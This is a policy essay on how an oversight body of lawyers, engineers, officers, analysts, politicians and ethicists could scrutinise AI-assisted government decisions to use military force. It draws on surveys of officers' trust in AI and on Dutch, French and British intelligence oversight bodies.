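| Attempts to hack the system, and the repairs that followed | Whether its security was reasonable |
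| The uses that the ministry approved | Whether analysts used the system for something nobody had reviewed |
| Instructions for labelling an event as an attack | Whether the system predicts armed attacks in the legal sense |
| The output and the written brief, with the times at which ministers saw them | What the government knew when it decided |
| Alternatives to force, and why officials expected them to fail | Whether force was necessary |
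| Objections, and the replies to them | Whether ministers honestly believed the warning |

Some of these records date from long before any crisis. Boutin argues that a state can be responsible for failures in developing or buying a system, and that an official who approves a machine's recommendation may have had no real influence on the outcome. In that case, an investigator would have to trace the error to the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

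The list of approved uses needs regular updating. The Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and, according to Assaad and Dorsey, its operators later used it for targeting. A legal review of the original tool would not have covered the new use.

The government may have to disclose some records within hours. Deeks argues that after the strike on the cruise ship, the owner of the vehicles should contact the victim state immediately and possibly share forensic evidence of the tampering, because the victim might otherwise strike back. Officials could not negotiate that disclosure with their intelligence agencies and a software supplier in the time available, so the lawyer who specialises in secrecy has to settle in peacetime what the government could show to a foreign state.

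Disclosure can also help a government that was right. Deeks and colleagues cite Israel's strike on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, where openness about the underlying information helped persuade other states that the strike was legitimate. They add that nobody will accept "the computer told us to" as an explanation for going to war.

Officials may resist keeping such records because a log of ignored warnings would damage them in a later inquiry. The legal member should therefore get the government to agree to the list before there is anything damaging to record.

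### The risk of predicted permissibility

The tests for self-defence require judgements about the future on which careful lawyers can disagree, such as whether an adversary will attack and whether talks would fail. Erskine describes a "risk of predicted permissibility", which is that officials will take an AI system's single answer as settling whether force is permissible.

Officials could make this error while sincerely trying to obey the law. They would still cite the Charter, but they would have come to treat force as lawful when a score exceeded some threshold, rather than when they judged it unavoidable.

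False certainty can build up when several programs work in sequence. Deeks and colleagues describe a cascade in which a small bias in one recommendation feeds into the next. For example, one program might slightly overestimate the chance of an attack, a second might then rate negotiation as too slow, and a third might recommend a larger strike. The minister would see only the final recommendation, which would rest on three plausible calculations.

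The law could also change. If several governments justified strikes with AI forecasts and other states did not object, a high score might gradually become accepted as a sign that an attack is imminent. This is speculative, but customary law develops through claims that other states tolerate.

Forecasts can also encourage restraint. Deeks and colleagues question whether leaders considering war carry out the detailed risk reviews common in health care. They think machine learning could prompt officials to compare the damage they might suffer by waiting with the damage they might cause by striking unnecessarily. Ministers who felt certain of an attack might hesitate if they learned that nearly three in four such alarms are false.

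A legal member can keep this benefit and reduce the risk by writing down, before anyone on the body sees the score, which facts the government would have to prove. Once the score arrives, the member can tell ministers which of those facts it supports and where lawyers would disagree even if the forecast were perfect.

### Whether the body should give an opinion on legality

The body's lawyers could tell ministers whether the proposed use of force would be lawful, or only whether the AI evidence can support the government's own legal advice.

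The argument for a full opinion is that evidence and law are hard to separate. Nobody can judge whether a forecast is reliable enough without knowing what it has to prove, which depends on how imminence is interpreted. Government lawyers may also be under pressure to find a legal basis for a decision leaders have already made. On 7 March 2003 Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised the prime minister that a further Security Council resolution would be the safest legal course before an invasion of Iraq, although he thought a reasonable case could be made without one. Ten days later, he concluded in a short statement to parliament that the invasion would be lawful and left out his doubts. A second opinion from independent lawyers who had seen the secret evidence might have made those doubts harder to omit.

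A full opinion on whether a war is legal would make the body a rival to the government's legal adviser, and a leader with two opinions can quote the more convenient one. The lawyers would need to see all the evidence, including reports from human sources that have nothing to do with AI. They would also draw the whole body into a decades-old dispute about Article 51 that engineers cannot help to resolve. A government willing to let outsiders check its software would probably be much less willing to let them declare its war illegal. A favourable opinion would give leaders even better political cover than a favourable report on the software.

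In a crisis, the narrower role is better if the government's lawyers have already put their legal test in writing. The body can then check the facts the test depends on. In the invented case, it would report that the alarm cannot show that an attack is unavoidable, and that nothing in the software's output shows that this is the last chance to prevent one. If the evidence would be enough under one reading of imminence but not another, the body's lawyers should say so and leave the choice of reading to the government's adviser.

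The drawback of this approach is that a government with a far-fetched legal theory, such as a right to destroy weapons that a neighbour might use in ten years, could receive a report that its evidence was sound. The report should therefore state the theory on its first page, so that readers can judge it as well as the evidence.

Before a crisis, the lawyers can give a full opinion on automated systems. They might have to decide whether domestic law allows a minister to authorise uncrewed vehicles to return fire, or whether the vehicles' programmed responses could breach the Charter even when the vehicles work as designed. For automated cyber defence, Deeks and colleagues suggest limiting the response to the minimum needed to halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation. The lawyers could recommend a similar limit for the vehicles.

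## What the military, intelligence and political members contribute

A lawful use of force can still be a disaster. The plan may not work, the source of the warning may be lying, or ministers may have misunderstood their advisers. Lawyers and engineers seldom have the experience to notice these faults, so the body also needs people who have planned operations, assessed intelligence or held political office.

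### How officers build options

Staff officers discard most of the military options they consider before ministers see a list. Sjøgren (2022), in *What Military Commanders do and how they do it*, interviewed 30 former and current NATO commanders and senior staff officers about this work. The staff follows a standard planning process, and the commander makes the key decisions using professional judgement. The commanders found the process useful but limited, because a good plan also needs surprise, creativity and risk. Sjøgren concluded that a staff left to itself tends to work mechanically, in pursuit of control and optimisation, and that a commander is needed to avoid a textbook solution the enemy could predict.

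*War, PowerPoint, and hypnotised chickens*, an article about a military headquarters and its templates, argues that staff routines rest on an unstated belief that war is a managerial problem with an optimal solution. Sjøgren (2025), in *Entering the war machine*, describes a multinational NATO headquarters that focused more on processing, or "feeding the beast", than on new ideas.

AI could make military planning more predictable, because software that ranks options by how well they fit doctrine and past operations will tend to favour the plan an adversary expects. A numerical score may also discourage anyone from reconsidering the choice. An officer on the oversight body can ask how many options the staff developed, who rejected the alternatives and why.

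Military staff sometimes develop only one course of action. A 2023 US Army planning handbook, which Karina Vold quotes in her work on military intuition, allows a commander to order this when time is very short. Ministers who receive one plan with a few variations may not realise that nobody examined an alternative. According to the handbook, tired commanders also begin to leave out important guidance as an operation continues. A member who has commanded troops might notice that an order doesn't specify when the force should stop, an omission a statistician could miss.

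Officers also know how equipment changes after delivery. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts computer scientist David Parnas's objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. Parnas pointed out that programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter to modify software, and that debugging notes remained on the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam. Such repairs made the software reliable, but they also mean the version in use may differ from the one the body tested. An officer would know to ask the operators, as well as the supplier, what has changed.

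No single officer can speak for the whole military. *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (Sjøgren, 2024) draws on fieldwork at a NATO division and 33 interviews to classify how officers differ in their understanding of doctrine. Officers' knowledge also varies with rank. A retired general may remember making the final choice but know little about how the staff narrowed the options, whereas a former colonel in the planning branch may have helped narrow them.

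### What an outsider can check in an intuitive judgement

Vold reads Sjøgren's interviews as showing that commanders decide by judgement, discretion and intuition. Her own argument centres on intuition, which she describes as fast and close to perception. An expert takes in a whole situation and sees at once which features matter, as a radiologist may recognise a disease at a glance. Thunholm similarly reports that experienced commanders recognise a type of situation and mentally simulate what would happen next, although planning manuals prescribe a different method.

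*The Role of Experience-Based Knowledge in Challenging Situations* quotes a Swedish platoon commander's account of an evening in Afghanistan in 2010. Half an hour before dark, men in black were watching the platoon from the roofs, women and children were steadily leaving the village, and a tank commander reported armed men advancing. An experienced officer would probably connect these facts immediately and expect an attack, while someone without that experience might not see why the departing families mattered.

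Suppose a general tells the cabinet that a neighbouring country's troop movements look like preparations for a real attack. Nobody else can directly check how the general reached that judgement. The general may not know which details prompted it, and any reasons offered afterwards may be rationalisations. In this respect an intuitive judgement is as opaque as a machine-learning system, although a general can answer follow-up questions and take responsibility for the answer. Another officer may not be a reliable check, since two people with the same training can share the same mistaken instinct.

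Members can still check the general's judgement indirectly. They can find out whether the facts behind it are true. They can ask the general what the neighbour would do next if the judgement were right, then watch whether it happens. They can also show the evidence to a second officer who hasn't heard the general's opinion, and ask how many comparable situations the general has faced and seen through to the end.

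Military intuition is less reliable on that last question. Vold stresses that intuition is specific to a field and develops through practice, in conditions where people can fail safely and study why a plan worked. A general who has moved armoured units dozens of times can judge well whether a column is ready to fight. But hardly anyone can learn from their mistakes about whether a neighbouring government will invade, because they have seen too few such decisions. The body should therefore give the general's intuition more weight on whether the neighbour could attack tomorrow than on whether it will.

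How much the body can check afterwards depends partly on how the officers worked. Alon observes in an article on strategic planning that orderly decision processes should help both decision makers and those who evaluate them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes two planning processes, a rapid one that relies on matching patterns and a slower one carried out by the commander's planning staff. The slower process presumably produces written records, while the rapid one may produce little more than an order. Wallin, in *Rethinking Military Planning*, argues from experience as a planner that modern war requires a shift towards more intuitive decisions. Intuition may suit a battle, but a cabinet that relied on it would give overseers very little to examine. A general who relies on intuition in the cabinet room could at least write down the judgement and what would change it.

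Vold wants AI to sharpen commanders' intuition and opposes using it to overrule them. She suggests software could narrow the list of options, draw diagrams that help commanders picture a situation, and detect fatigue through wearable devices. She leaves open whether these benefits outweigh the risks. Her proposal to narrow the list is in tension with Sjøgren's interviews, because Vold would train software for comparing military manoeuvres on doctrine, field manuals and past battles, which are also the sources of textbook solutions. Software that suggested options the staff had overlooked might help more, because it would counteract their habits.

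### What officers say they trust

Officers on the body will bring their own attitudes to AI. The most detailed evidence about senior American officers comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future American generals and admirals study. He received nearly 100 good responses, according to *Trust but Verify*, his account of the survey for the Modern War Institute. He chose the officers because he could reach them, so they do not represent the whole US military.

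Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate several versions of something while the researcher varies many of its features at random. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. Every officer read nine descriptions of a new military AI technology and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5, which produced more than 800 ratings. The descriptions varied in nine ways:

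- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of soldiers it saved
- its contribution to the mission
- whether it was subject to American regulation, international regulation or none
- which other country had adopted it

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the main effects:

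| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

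One point on the original five-point scale equals 0.25 here. On that original scale, heavy civilian casualties lowered trust by more than a point, and international regulation raised it by a little over a third of a point. The platform and the other adopters made no clear difference to trust, even when the other adopter was China or Russia.

The officers in Lushenko's study seem to have cared much more about whether the technology was regulated than about who regulated it. Their average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful, so the figures only weakly support his emphasis on international oversight. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted the technology more, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

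Lushenko's survey asked officers about oversight in the sense of regulation, not about a standing body that reads their plans. Officers could easily welcome an international rule and still resent a committee. If the body's existence made officers trust a bad system more, it would do harm. Lushenko also suggests that broad regulation may appeal to officers partly because it spreads the blame for accidents, whereas Sienknecht wants her oversight body to do the opposite.

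The experiment is also weak evidence of how officers would behave in a crisis. They imagined a large war against a peer adversary, in which the US Army had adopted the new technology, so none of them was considering whether to start a war. *Trust but Verify* presents the results as evidence about working with AI on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably carry over to strategy, because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategic aims, but he invites doubters to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. The officers also knew how many people the technology had killed or saved before they rated it, which nobody knows when making a real decision. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce lack of sleep or anxiety. An officer who reports distrusting AI in a survey might still accept its warning when tired or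 anxious.

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study with a more realistic task, in which researchers built a close copy of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or under-trust, especially when many civilians were at risk. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. The study was again about targeting rather than decisions to resort to force, but it gives the body a reason to check whether officers are dismissing good warnings as well as accepting bad ones.

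Senior officers may also misjudge how their juniors use AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American officer cadets. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept lower accuracy if the technology contributed greatly to the mission. A body whose military members are all retired generals should not assume that junior officers using AI are as cautious as those members are.

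### How analysts weigh sources

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier didn't say so, and some newspapers reported a threat to British bases in Cyprus.

An intelligence analyst reading the draft would have asked who told the source about the 45 minutes, how that person knew, and which weapons they meant. Analysts judge the source and the information separately, because a source's track record doesn't establish whether a particular report is true. They also consider the source's motives, since an exile who hopes for an invasion has a reason to exaggerate, even if their other reports were all accurate.

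If a language model summarises a satellite image, an intercepted call and an exile's story in a single sentence, the reader may no longer be able to tell which claim came from which source. An analyst on the body would separate the claims by source before anyone discussed what the summary meant.

Sarah Logan, in her brief for Erskine's collection, argues that language models worsen two problems that intelligence agencies already have. She calls the first "information scarcity". Companies control most of the data needed to build the models and have little reason to cooperate with the agencies. The second is "epistemic scarcity", a shortage of material from which anyone could reach a sound judgement. Models also lack this material because their training text is mostly online and in English.

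An experienced intelligence analyst knows what their agency has failed to collect. If ministers ask whether a neighbouring country's president has decided to invade, an AI model may give a fluent answer based on newspaper commentary. The analyst might reply that the agency has no source close to the president, which could be the most important fact in the discussion.

Logan also thinks authoritarian states can collect online data from private companies more easily, which puts Western states at a disadvantage. That disadvantage could tempt agencies to adopt tools before they understand them. She notes that many Australian agencies have set up AI governance boards and pay attention to ethics, but argues that ethical use in national security must include "well-informed, sceptical use". To make testing more rigorous, she proposes a test site where agencies could try tools before buying them.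 An analyst on the oversight body could write some of the test questions, including several for which the tool should respond that nobody knows the answer.

As overseers, analysts may defend an assessment because their old colleagues wrote it, or distrust a system that detected something their agency missed. The statistician's comparison of the system with unaided analysts would help expose both faults.

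### What political experience adds

A former minister would have seen a different danger in the 45-minute claim. The number was short and frightening, so people would remember it and forget its qualifications. Tony Blair, who made the case for war, later told parliament that when MPs voted on it he had not known the claim concerned only battlefield weapons, although others in his government did know.

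A political member who has worked in a minister's office knows how advice can be misread there. The minister may read a two-page summary between meetings, remember one figure and ask an aide whether it is solid. The aide says yes, meaning that the agency stands by the report, but the minister takes this to mean that the weapons in the report exist. The political member can read the body's draft advice as a tired minister would and tell the engineers which sentence the minister will remember.

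Political members can also anticipate what a government will have to explain. Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University argues in her brief for Erskine's collection that technical transparency should not come at the expense of social and political transparency. Citizens could learn something about a warning system from its published error rate, but not why ministers thought war was necessary. Before a decision, someone with parliamentary experience could ask which part of the case for force the minister could not explain to legislators. If that part is the AI forecast, the government needs either better evidence or a case that doesn't depend on the forecast.

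Neil Renic is concerned with a deeper kind of political knowledge, a sense of the tragic side of violence. In Erskine's collection, he argues that the speed, inflexibility and false confidence of AI-assisted decisions dull this sense, and he expects governments to use force unwisely or immorally more often as a result. He blames an exaggerated faith in optimisation, which tries to remove every inefficiency from a decision. He compares this to the supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because companies had designed them to deliver just enough, just in time. He wants decisions on force to retain some "slack", so that people have room to think of a new response when the software can't handle events.

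In a cabinet, slack might mean another day for talks, or a minister who keeps asking who would govern the neighbour's capital after a victory. Software that compares strike plans by cost, speed and expected losses leaves that question out unless somebody adds it. A political member could insist on discussing it, even though this slows the meeting.

Renic's argument is theoretical, and no experiment has shown that leaders who use AI make less wise decisions about war than leaders who don't. Sjøgren's interviews suggest that military staffs were already inclined to optimise, so software may only strengthen an old habit. Political experience doesn't guarantee wisdom either, since experienced politicians have led their countries into many ruinous wars. A government choosing a political member should therefore consider both the offices a candidate has held and how they behaved in them, including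 whether they ever changed course after hearing unwelcome advice.

### Serving or retired officers

Serving officers know the current plans and software, and they hold the clearances to discuss them. Their knowledge is hard to replace because military AI changes quickly. A general who retired in 2020 left before language models became everyday tools in headquarters. The people who use a system may also answer a serving officer more frankly than they would an outsider.

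Retired officers are freer to disagree than serving ones. A serving brigadier who tells ministers that the chief of defence's plan depends on a bad forecast may end their career, and can't easily explain the disagreement in public. A retired officer could resign and publish their reasons, within the limits of official secrecy, as Parnas did when he left the advisory panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative. But many retired officers take jobs with defence suppliers, and they would need a cooling-off period before joining the body.

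It makes sense to appoint recently retired officers as members, because independence matters more for people who have a say in the conclusions. Serving officers could advise them, since current knowledge matters more in that role. The same applies to intelligence analysts, because serving analysts who were members would have to judge assessments by the people who decide their promotions.

### Sitting legislators or former ministers

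A legislator is the only member of the oversight body whom voters can remove. Erskine includes legislatures among the bodies that remain responsible for decisions to use force. If parliament has to approve the decision, a legislator on the oversight body could tell colleagues that an elected member had seen the secret evidence. Otherwise, parliament might have to rely entirely on a minister's assurances.

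However, a legislator might advise on the evidence and vote on the war the same day. Secrecy could prevent them from explaining their doubts in the debate, so colleagues might take their silence for agreement. Party loyalty also gives members of the governing party a reason to play down faults in the evidence and opposition members a reason to exaggerate them.

Former ministers have no vote on the decision to use force, and they know what it is like to receive a warning that may be false. They can describe the pressure from allies and the press, and how hard it is to be the only person in a meeting who wants to wait. But some have past decisions of their own to defend, and most will find it uncomfortable to tell friends in the cabinet that they are about to make a mistake.

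Former ministers are usually a better choice than legislators for advice during a crisis. Leaving legislators off the body lets them question it from outside and vote independently. The case for including a legislator is much stronger where parliament has no other way to examine secret evidence, because excluding legislators would then leave the government to oversee itself.

### Ethicists and civil society

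One reason to give seats to the experts in ethics and civil society on Sienknecht's list is that they may know something the other members don't. Another is that they may speak for the public.

One of Lushenko's officers was willing to accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers. An ethicist would notice that this treats a foreign civilian's life and a soldier's life as interchangeable, and would know the arguments about whether soldiers should accept greater danger to protect civilians. The officer's view may be defensible, but if somebody has made it a setting in the software, ministers should know they are adopting it. Civil society groups can have more practical knowledge. Someone who has spent years documenting civilian deaths may know that families shelter in a building marked as a warehouse on the military's map.

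Sceptics reply that moral expertise differs from statistical expertise. One statistician can show that another has miscalculated a probability, but two ethicists may disagree about a first strike without either having made a mistake. Citizens have no obvious reason to defer to a professor on whether their country should risk a war. Lushenko also found that civilian casualties affected officers' trust more than anything else he measured, which suggests that ethicists are not the only people who would raise moral concerns.

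One argument for representation is that the public pays for a war and supplies the people who fight it. Officials who have spent their careers in secret meetings may forget how a decision will look to everyone else, and a member from outside government could remind them. But outside members, such as the director of a human rights charity or a professor of philosophy, are unelected, and their views may be far from those of most voters. Once they have read secret evidence, they also can't consult anyone about it.

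The argument for appointing people for their knowledge is stronger, provided the government says what it expects each person to know. It could appoint an ethicist to find the value judgements hidden in a system's settings, or a casualty researcher to question the system's estimates of civilian harm. The public's view is easier to obtain in peacetime, through open debate in parliament.

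## How comparable bodies mix their expertise

Governments rarely let outsiders question a decision to go to war before they have made it. But several let outsiders examine other secret decisions, such as whose phone an intelligence service may tap, and Britain and the Netherlands each appointed a panel to examine how the government had decided on the Iraq war. None of these bodies does the work Sienknecht has in mind, but their laws and records show what a particular mix of members managed to do and what it missed.

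The TIB is the Dutch commission that reviews requests to use intrusive intelligence powers, and the CNCTR is its French counterpart. Britain has two rows for intelligence because judges make the decisions and a separate panel of technologists advises them.

| Body | Members | Professions | Powers | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIB, Netherlands | 3 | The law requires two with at least six years in the judiciary | Can stop a service from using a power that the minister approved | Written requests and answers to questions, but not the services' systems |
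| CNCTR, France | 9 | The law requires four legislators, four senior judges and one communications expert | Advises the prime minister, and a court must rule if the prime minister overrides its objection | Direct access to records and collected data |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Judicial Commissioners, UK | Not fixed | The law requires current or former senior judges | Approve or refuse warrants | Wide access to the agencies' records |
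| Technology Advisory Panel, UK | 5 | Chosen for computing, engineering, mathematics and cryptography | Advises the commissioners | Has supported secret inspections |
| Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, Australia | 1 | The law requires none | Can compel evidence, but only recommends | Wide access to the agencies' records |
| Iraq Inquiry, UK | 5 | Chosen: two historians, a diplomat, a civil servant and a leader of public bodies | Reported, without power to compel witnesses | Saw secret papers, but had to negotiate what to publish |
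| Davids Committee, Netherlands | 7 | Chosen: mainly lawyers and historians, with a former diplomat | Reported, without power to compel witnesses | Saw secret papers |

Nobody in the table holds a seat because they are a military officer or an intelligence analyst. This is probably because none of the bodies has to tell a minister whether an enemy is about to attack. The permanent bodies mostly check whether surveillance is lawful, and the inquiries examined past events.

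### Two judges and an engineer

Before the Dutch intelligence services hack a computer or tap a phone, a panel called the TIB must normally review the minister's approval. If the TIB finds the approval unlawful, the service may not use the power. Hubert writes in *My New Part Time Job* that the people rewriting the Dutch intelligence law in 2016 decided the panel needed a technical member as well as judges. Hubert held that seat until 2022 and had earlier worked for the civilian intelligence service.

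The law protects the technical seat less firmly than the other two. In *Spreektekst M. Moussault bij PEGA Commissie dd 24 januari 2023*, Moussault (2023), then chair of the TIB, explained the arrangement to a European Parliament committee investigating spyware. At least two of the three members must have six or more years' experience in the judiciary, but for the third seat the law only "offers room" for someone with technical expertise. A government could therefore lawfully appoint a third judge. She told the committee that technical expertise had proved very important.

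Her example was the rule that a service must use the least intrusive method that will achieve its aim. A judge can ask whether there is a less intrusive way to read a suspect's messages, but it takes an engineer to know whether the service could get them from one phone or has to break into a server that thousands of other people use.

A clearer example is a 2025 hacking request from the military intelligence service that did not describe the operation's specific technical risks. According to the TIB's 2025 annual report, the commission already knew that such risks existed and that the service could have described them. It ruled the approval unlawful because, without that description, neither the minister nor the TIB could make an informed judgement about whether the hack was proportionate. Judges who knew only what the request contained would have had trouble noticing the omission.

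The TIB's technical expertise extends beyond its one engineer. Three deputy members with a similar mix of backgrounds step in when the regular members are unavailable, and technical and legal advisers on its staff prepare the decisions. At the end of 2025, 17 people worked there, and the budget for the year was €2.15 million, so a defence ministry would struggle to use the TIB as evidence that an oversight body costs too much.

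### What refusals achieved

The TIB reviewed 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 of the approvals (4.5 per cent) unlawful. Disproportionate or poorly justified intrusion was the most common fault and contributed to more than half of these rulings. But the services won approval for nearly 70 per cent of the rejected requests after revising them, for example by planning to use the power in fewer cases. Only 60 requests (1.3 per cent of the total) remained rejected.

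The TIB mostly changed operations rather than stopping them. A body that scrutinised decisions on war might similarly lead ministers to ask the military for a smaller plan. But the services revise their requests because a refusal binds them, whereas ministers could ignore an advisory report.

Some of the TIB's work was avoidable. It attributes over a quarter of its findings of unlawfulness against the civilian service, and about 15 per cent of those against the military service, to carelessness such as missing information or an incomplete description of the method. It partly blames policy choices, made mainly by the civilian service, that reduced internal legal checks. An overseer of decisions on force could lose hours in the same way. Analysts who know that experts will read a warning after them may check it less carefully, leaving the experts to ask for missing information.

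The TIB also learns from seeing the same operations repeatedly. Approvals generally last three months, so a long operation needs repeated approval, and the services have to report what the power has produced. This has allowed the TIB to compare the results of intercepting internet cables with the services' high expectations. In its reports for 2024 and 2025, it expressed concern that the method intruded on many people's privacy but had yielded little relevant information. It acknowledged that the method could be useful.

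This practice could carry over to warning systems. A ministry could approve a system for a year at a time and, before each renewal, require a list of its alarms and what happened after each one. The members would soon learn, in peacetime, whether the system often misidentified exercises as invasions.

### Threats the TIB does not assess

The TIB checks whether a service's written request gives enough support for the threat it describes, and whether that threat justifies the power requested. Moussault stressed that the TIB doesn't make its own evaluation of the threat. This makes the Dutch mix of two judges and an engineer workable, because they can tell whether a service has supported its claim that someone is a spy even if none of them has experience catching spies.

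A body that oversees decisions on force would have to go further. The morning brief in the invented case might well have passed such a test, because only members who examined what lay behind it could see its faults. Copying the TIB's membership would leave out most of those members, including the intelligence analyst and the officer.

The TIB also depends on what others tell it, because it can ask questions or request a presentation but has no access to the services' information systems. In 2025 the defence minister appealed against one of its rulings to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The court annulled the ruling because it was based on incorrect facts. The TIB had assumed a different scope for the approval, and a different method of reducing the data, from those the minister intended.

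The case shows that having members from the right professions doesn't protect a body against a misleading or unclear document. One case doesn't show that the TIB often gets its facts wrong, and members with full access can misunderstand an operation too. The Dutch system has a partial remedy in a second body, the CTIVD, which can see all the services' documents and systems. According to Moussault, the CTIVD can check whether the minister and the TIB received adequate information.

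Secrecy limits what the TIB can tell the public. Moussault could not tell the European Parliament which hacking tools the services use, or even which ones they don't. If there were only two possible tools and she ruled one out, she would reveal that the services used the other. The TIB still publishes the number of its refusals and the reasons for them, and adds a secret appendix for parliament's intelligence committee. An oversight body for decisions on force could similarly tell the public the number and type of faults it finds in the systems it tests, and give cleared legislators the details.

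### How quickly a mixed body can work

The TIB handles almost 100 requests a week, about 96 per cent of them within a week of the minister's approval. A member who read every request in a 40-hour week would have about 27 minutes for each. The TIB probably keeps up this pace because staff prepare the decisions and many operations are familiar.

A government might consider going to war once in a decade, so the members of an oversight body would have to build that kind of familiarity through exercises and tests. Even then, they would be less practised than the TIB, which makes decisions every week.

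The Dutch urgent procedure seems closer to decision-making in a crisis. It applies when a service must act within seven days of learning that it needs a power. The minister can then approve the request orally and the service can begin at once. The TIB reviews the written version afterwards. Services used this procedure for 2.9 per cent of requests in 2025, and the TIB found that they had wrongly invoked it in only four cases. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which a judge reviews an urgent warrant within three working days.

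These procedures work because most of the damage is reversible. If the TIB finds an urgent approval unlawful, the service has to destroy everything it collected. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so a review three days after a first strike could investigate the decision but not prevent the harm.

French law sets tighter deadlines, giving the CNCTR 24 hours to advise on a routine request and 72 hours if a group of members considers it. But one of the judges can give the 24-hour opinion alone, without the legislators or the communications expert. Anyone designing a body for crises should look at who takes part in its fastest procedure, because the balanced membership listed in the law may not be involved in the most urgent decisions. In the invented case, if the chair had answered ministers alone at noon, they would have received one person's view as if it were the opinion of all six members.

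### The Dutch redesign

In *On my resignation as regulator of the Dutch intelligence and security services*, Hubert objected to a bill that would mostly eliminate his role of analysing technical risks and would move significant parts of oversight from before an operation to during or after it. The bill took effect as a temporary law in July 2024, and for some powers it replaced the TIB's advance review with binding supervision by the CTIVD.

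The technical seat survived, and the TIB made its ruling on undescribed hacking risks under the new law, so Hubert's fear was only partly borne out. Still, his resignation illustrates the danger that a government can keep an expert's seat on a mixed body but take away the work that gave the expert a reason to serve.

The temporary law also gave ministers the right to appeal. The TIB reports that its rulings have become much longer as a result, because each one must now cover every legal element in full, including those that raised no problem. Before, a ruling only had to make clear to the service what was wrong. The extra writing has taken up the small staff's time and delayed some operations. An appeal right can thus make a mixed panel more like a court, with more of its time spent on legal drafting. That would be a problem for a body that has until evening to explain a forecast.

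In late August 2026 the Dutch government began consulting on a permanent replacement. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), the provisional record of a debate in the lower house on 3 September, describes a plan to merge the TIB and the CTIVD into one body. Members of parliament expect to consider the bill in 2027, so its details could change. Barbara Kathmann, of the party Progressief Nederland, thought a single overseer could be a good idea, but complained that many of the new safeguards restricted oversight.

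The Dutch government's draft *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* would change the required professions. In the department that reviews requests, only one member would need six years' experience as a judge. The member who handles complaints and at least one of the two members who supervise operations would need a law degree. The article on qualifications lists no technical training. Reserving fewer seats for judges would leave more room for other experts, but a government could choose not to appoint any.

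The departments for supervision and complaints could access the services' data directly, summon witnesses, hire experts and enter any building, though they would need the occupant's consent to enter a private home. The articles that grant these powers do not extend them to the department that reviews requests, although it could presumably learn a good deal from its colleagues. On appeal, the court could add an expert who is not a judge to the panel hearing the case. The draft would also require the services to record their use of certain algorithms, which it calls "risk applications".

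The TIB and the CTIVD both support a merger, arguing that an overseer who reviews a request and then follows the operation to its end can judge risks better and intervene where it is most useful. The argument applies reasonably well to decisions on war. Members who had already tested a warning system would recognise a change in it during a crisis. They could also check afterwards whether their advice had been good, though they might be slow to see that it had been bad.

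### Technologists without a vote

Britain has more technical experts in its system than the Netherlands, but gives them less power. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the Judicial Commissioners decide whether to approve a minister's warrant. The Commissioner's office states in *Technology Advisory Panel* that the panel makes no decisions and that its advice cannot constrain the Commissioners' decisions. The *Advisory bodies* sections of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 let the Commissioner appoint as many panel members as he considers necessary.

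The body currently has five members. The chair, Muffy Calder, is a computing scientist who models complex systems that depend on sensors. Alison Etheridge is a professor of probability, and Richard Mortier works on computing and how people interact with data. John Davies is an engineer who has worked for a government agency, a defence contractor and small security companies. Duncan Attwell has spent over 30 years in cryptography, signals and cyber security.

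Together they have most of the expertise that the technical members of an oversight body would need. Etheridge could ask what a score means, Calder could examine how the parts of a system affect each other, and Davies and Attwell could look for tampering. Mortier's work comes closest to the study of how people use an output, though nobody on the panel is a psychologist. A single technical member, as on the TIB, could not cover all these areas.

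The panel has done more than write papers. In 2019 its members joined inspections and gave briefings on subjects such as encryption, drones and machine learning, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. They also gave "crucial support" to an investigation into a serious compliance failure with significant implications for national security. IPCO was assessing its own panel, but the claim is plausible because a judge investigating what happened to data inside a large computer system would need someone who understood the system.

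Much of the panel's other work is slow and educational. IPCO has published the panel's short explanation of cloud computing, its report on metrics, and its paper on factors that affect intrusion into privacy, with an aide-memoire. An oversight body for decisions on force could use similar notes, such as a two-page explanation of false alarms. Reading it in a quiet month might help a minister more than a lecture on the night of a warning.

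The weakness of the British arrangement is that judges may not consult the separate panel because they don't realise a question is technical. On the TIB, the engineer can read the same request as the judges and spot a technical problem they have missed. The ministers in the invented case thought they understood the figure of 0.85, so they probably wouldn't have asked an expert in probability about it.

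The members' other jobs would also be a problem in a crisis. Calder is a vice-principal of the University of Glasgow and Mortier is president of a Cambridge college. Such people can test a system over several months, but a government couldn't count on gathering them the same day, so it would need at least one technical member on call. Britain does seem to value continuity, since IPCO (2026) announced that Calder would serve another two years as chair.

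### Legislators and a single inspector

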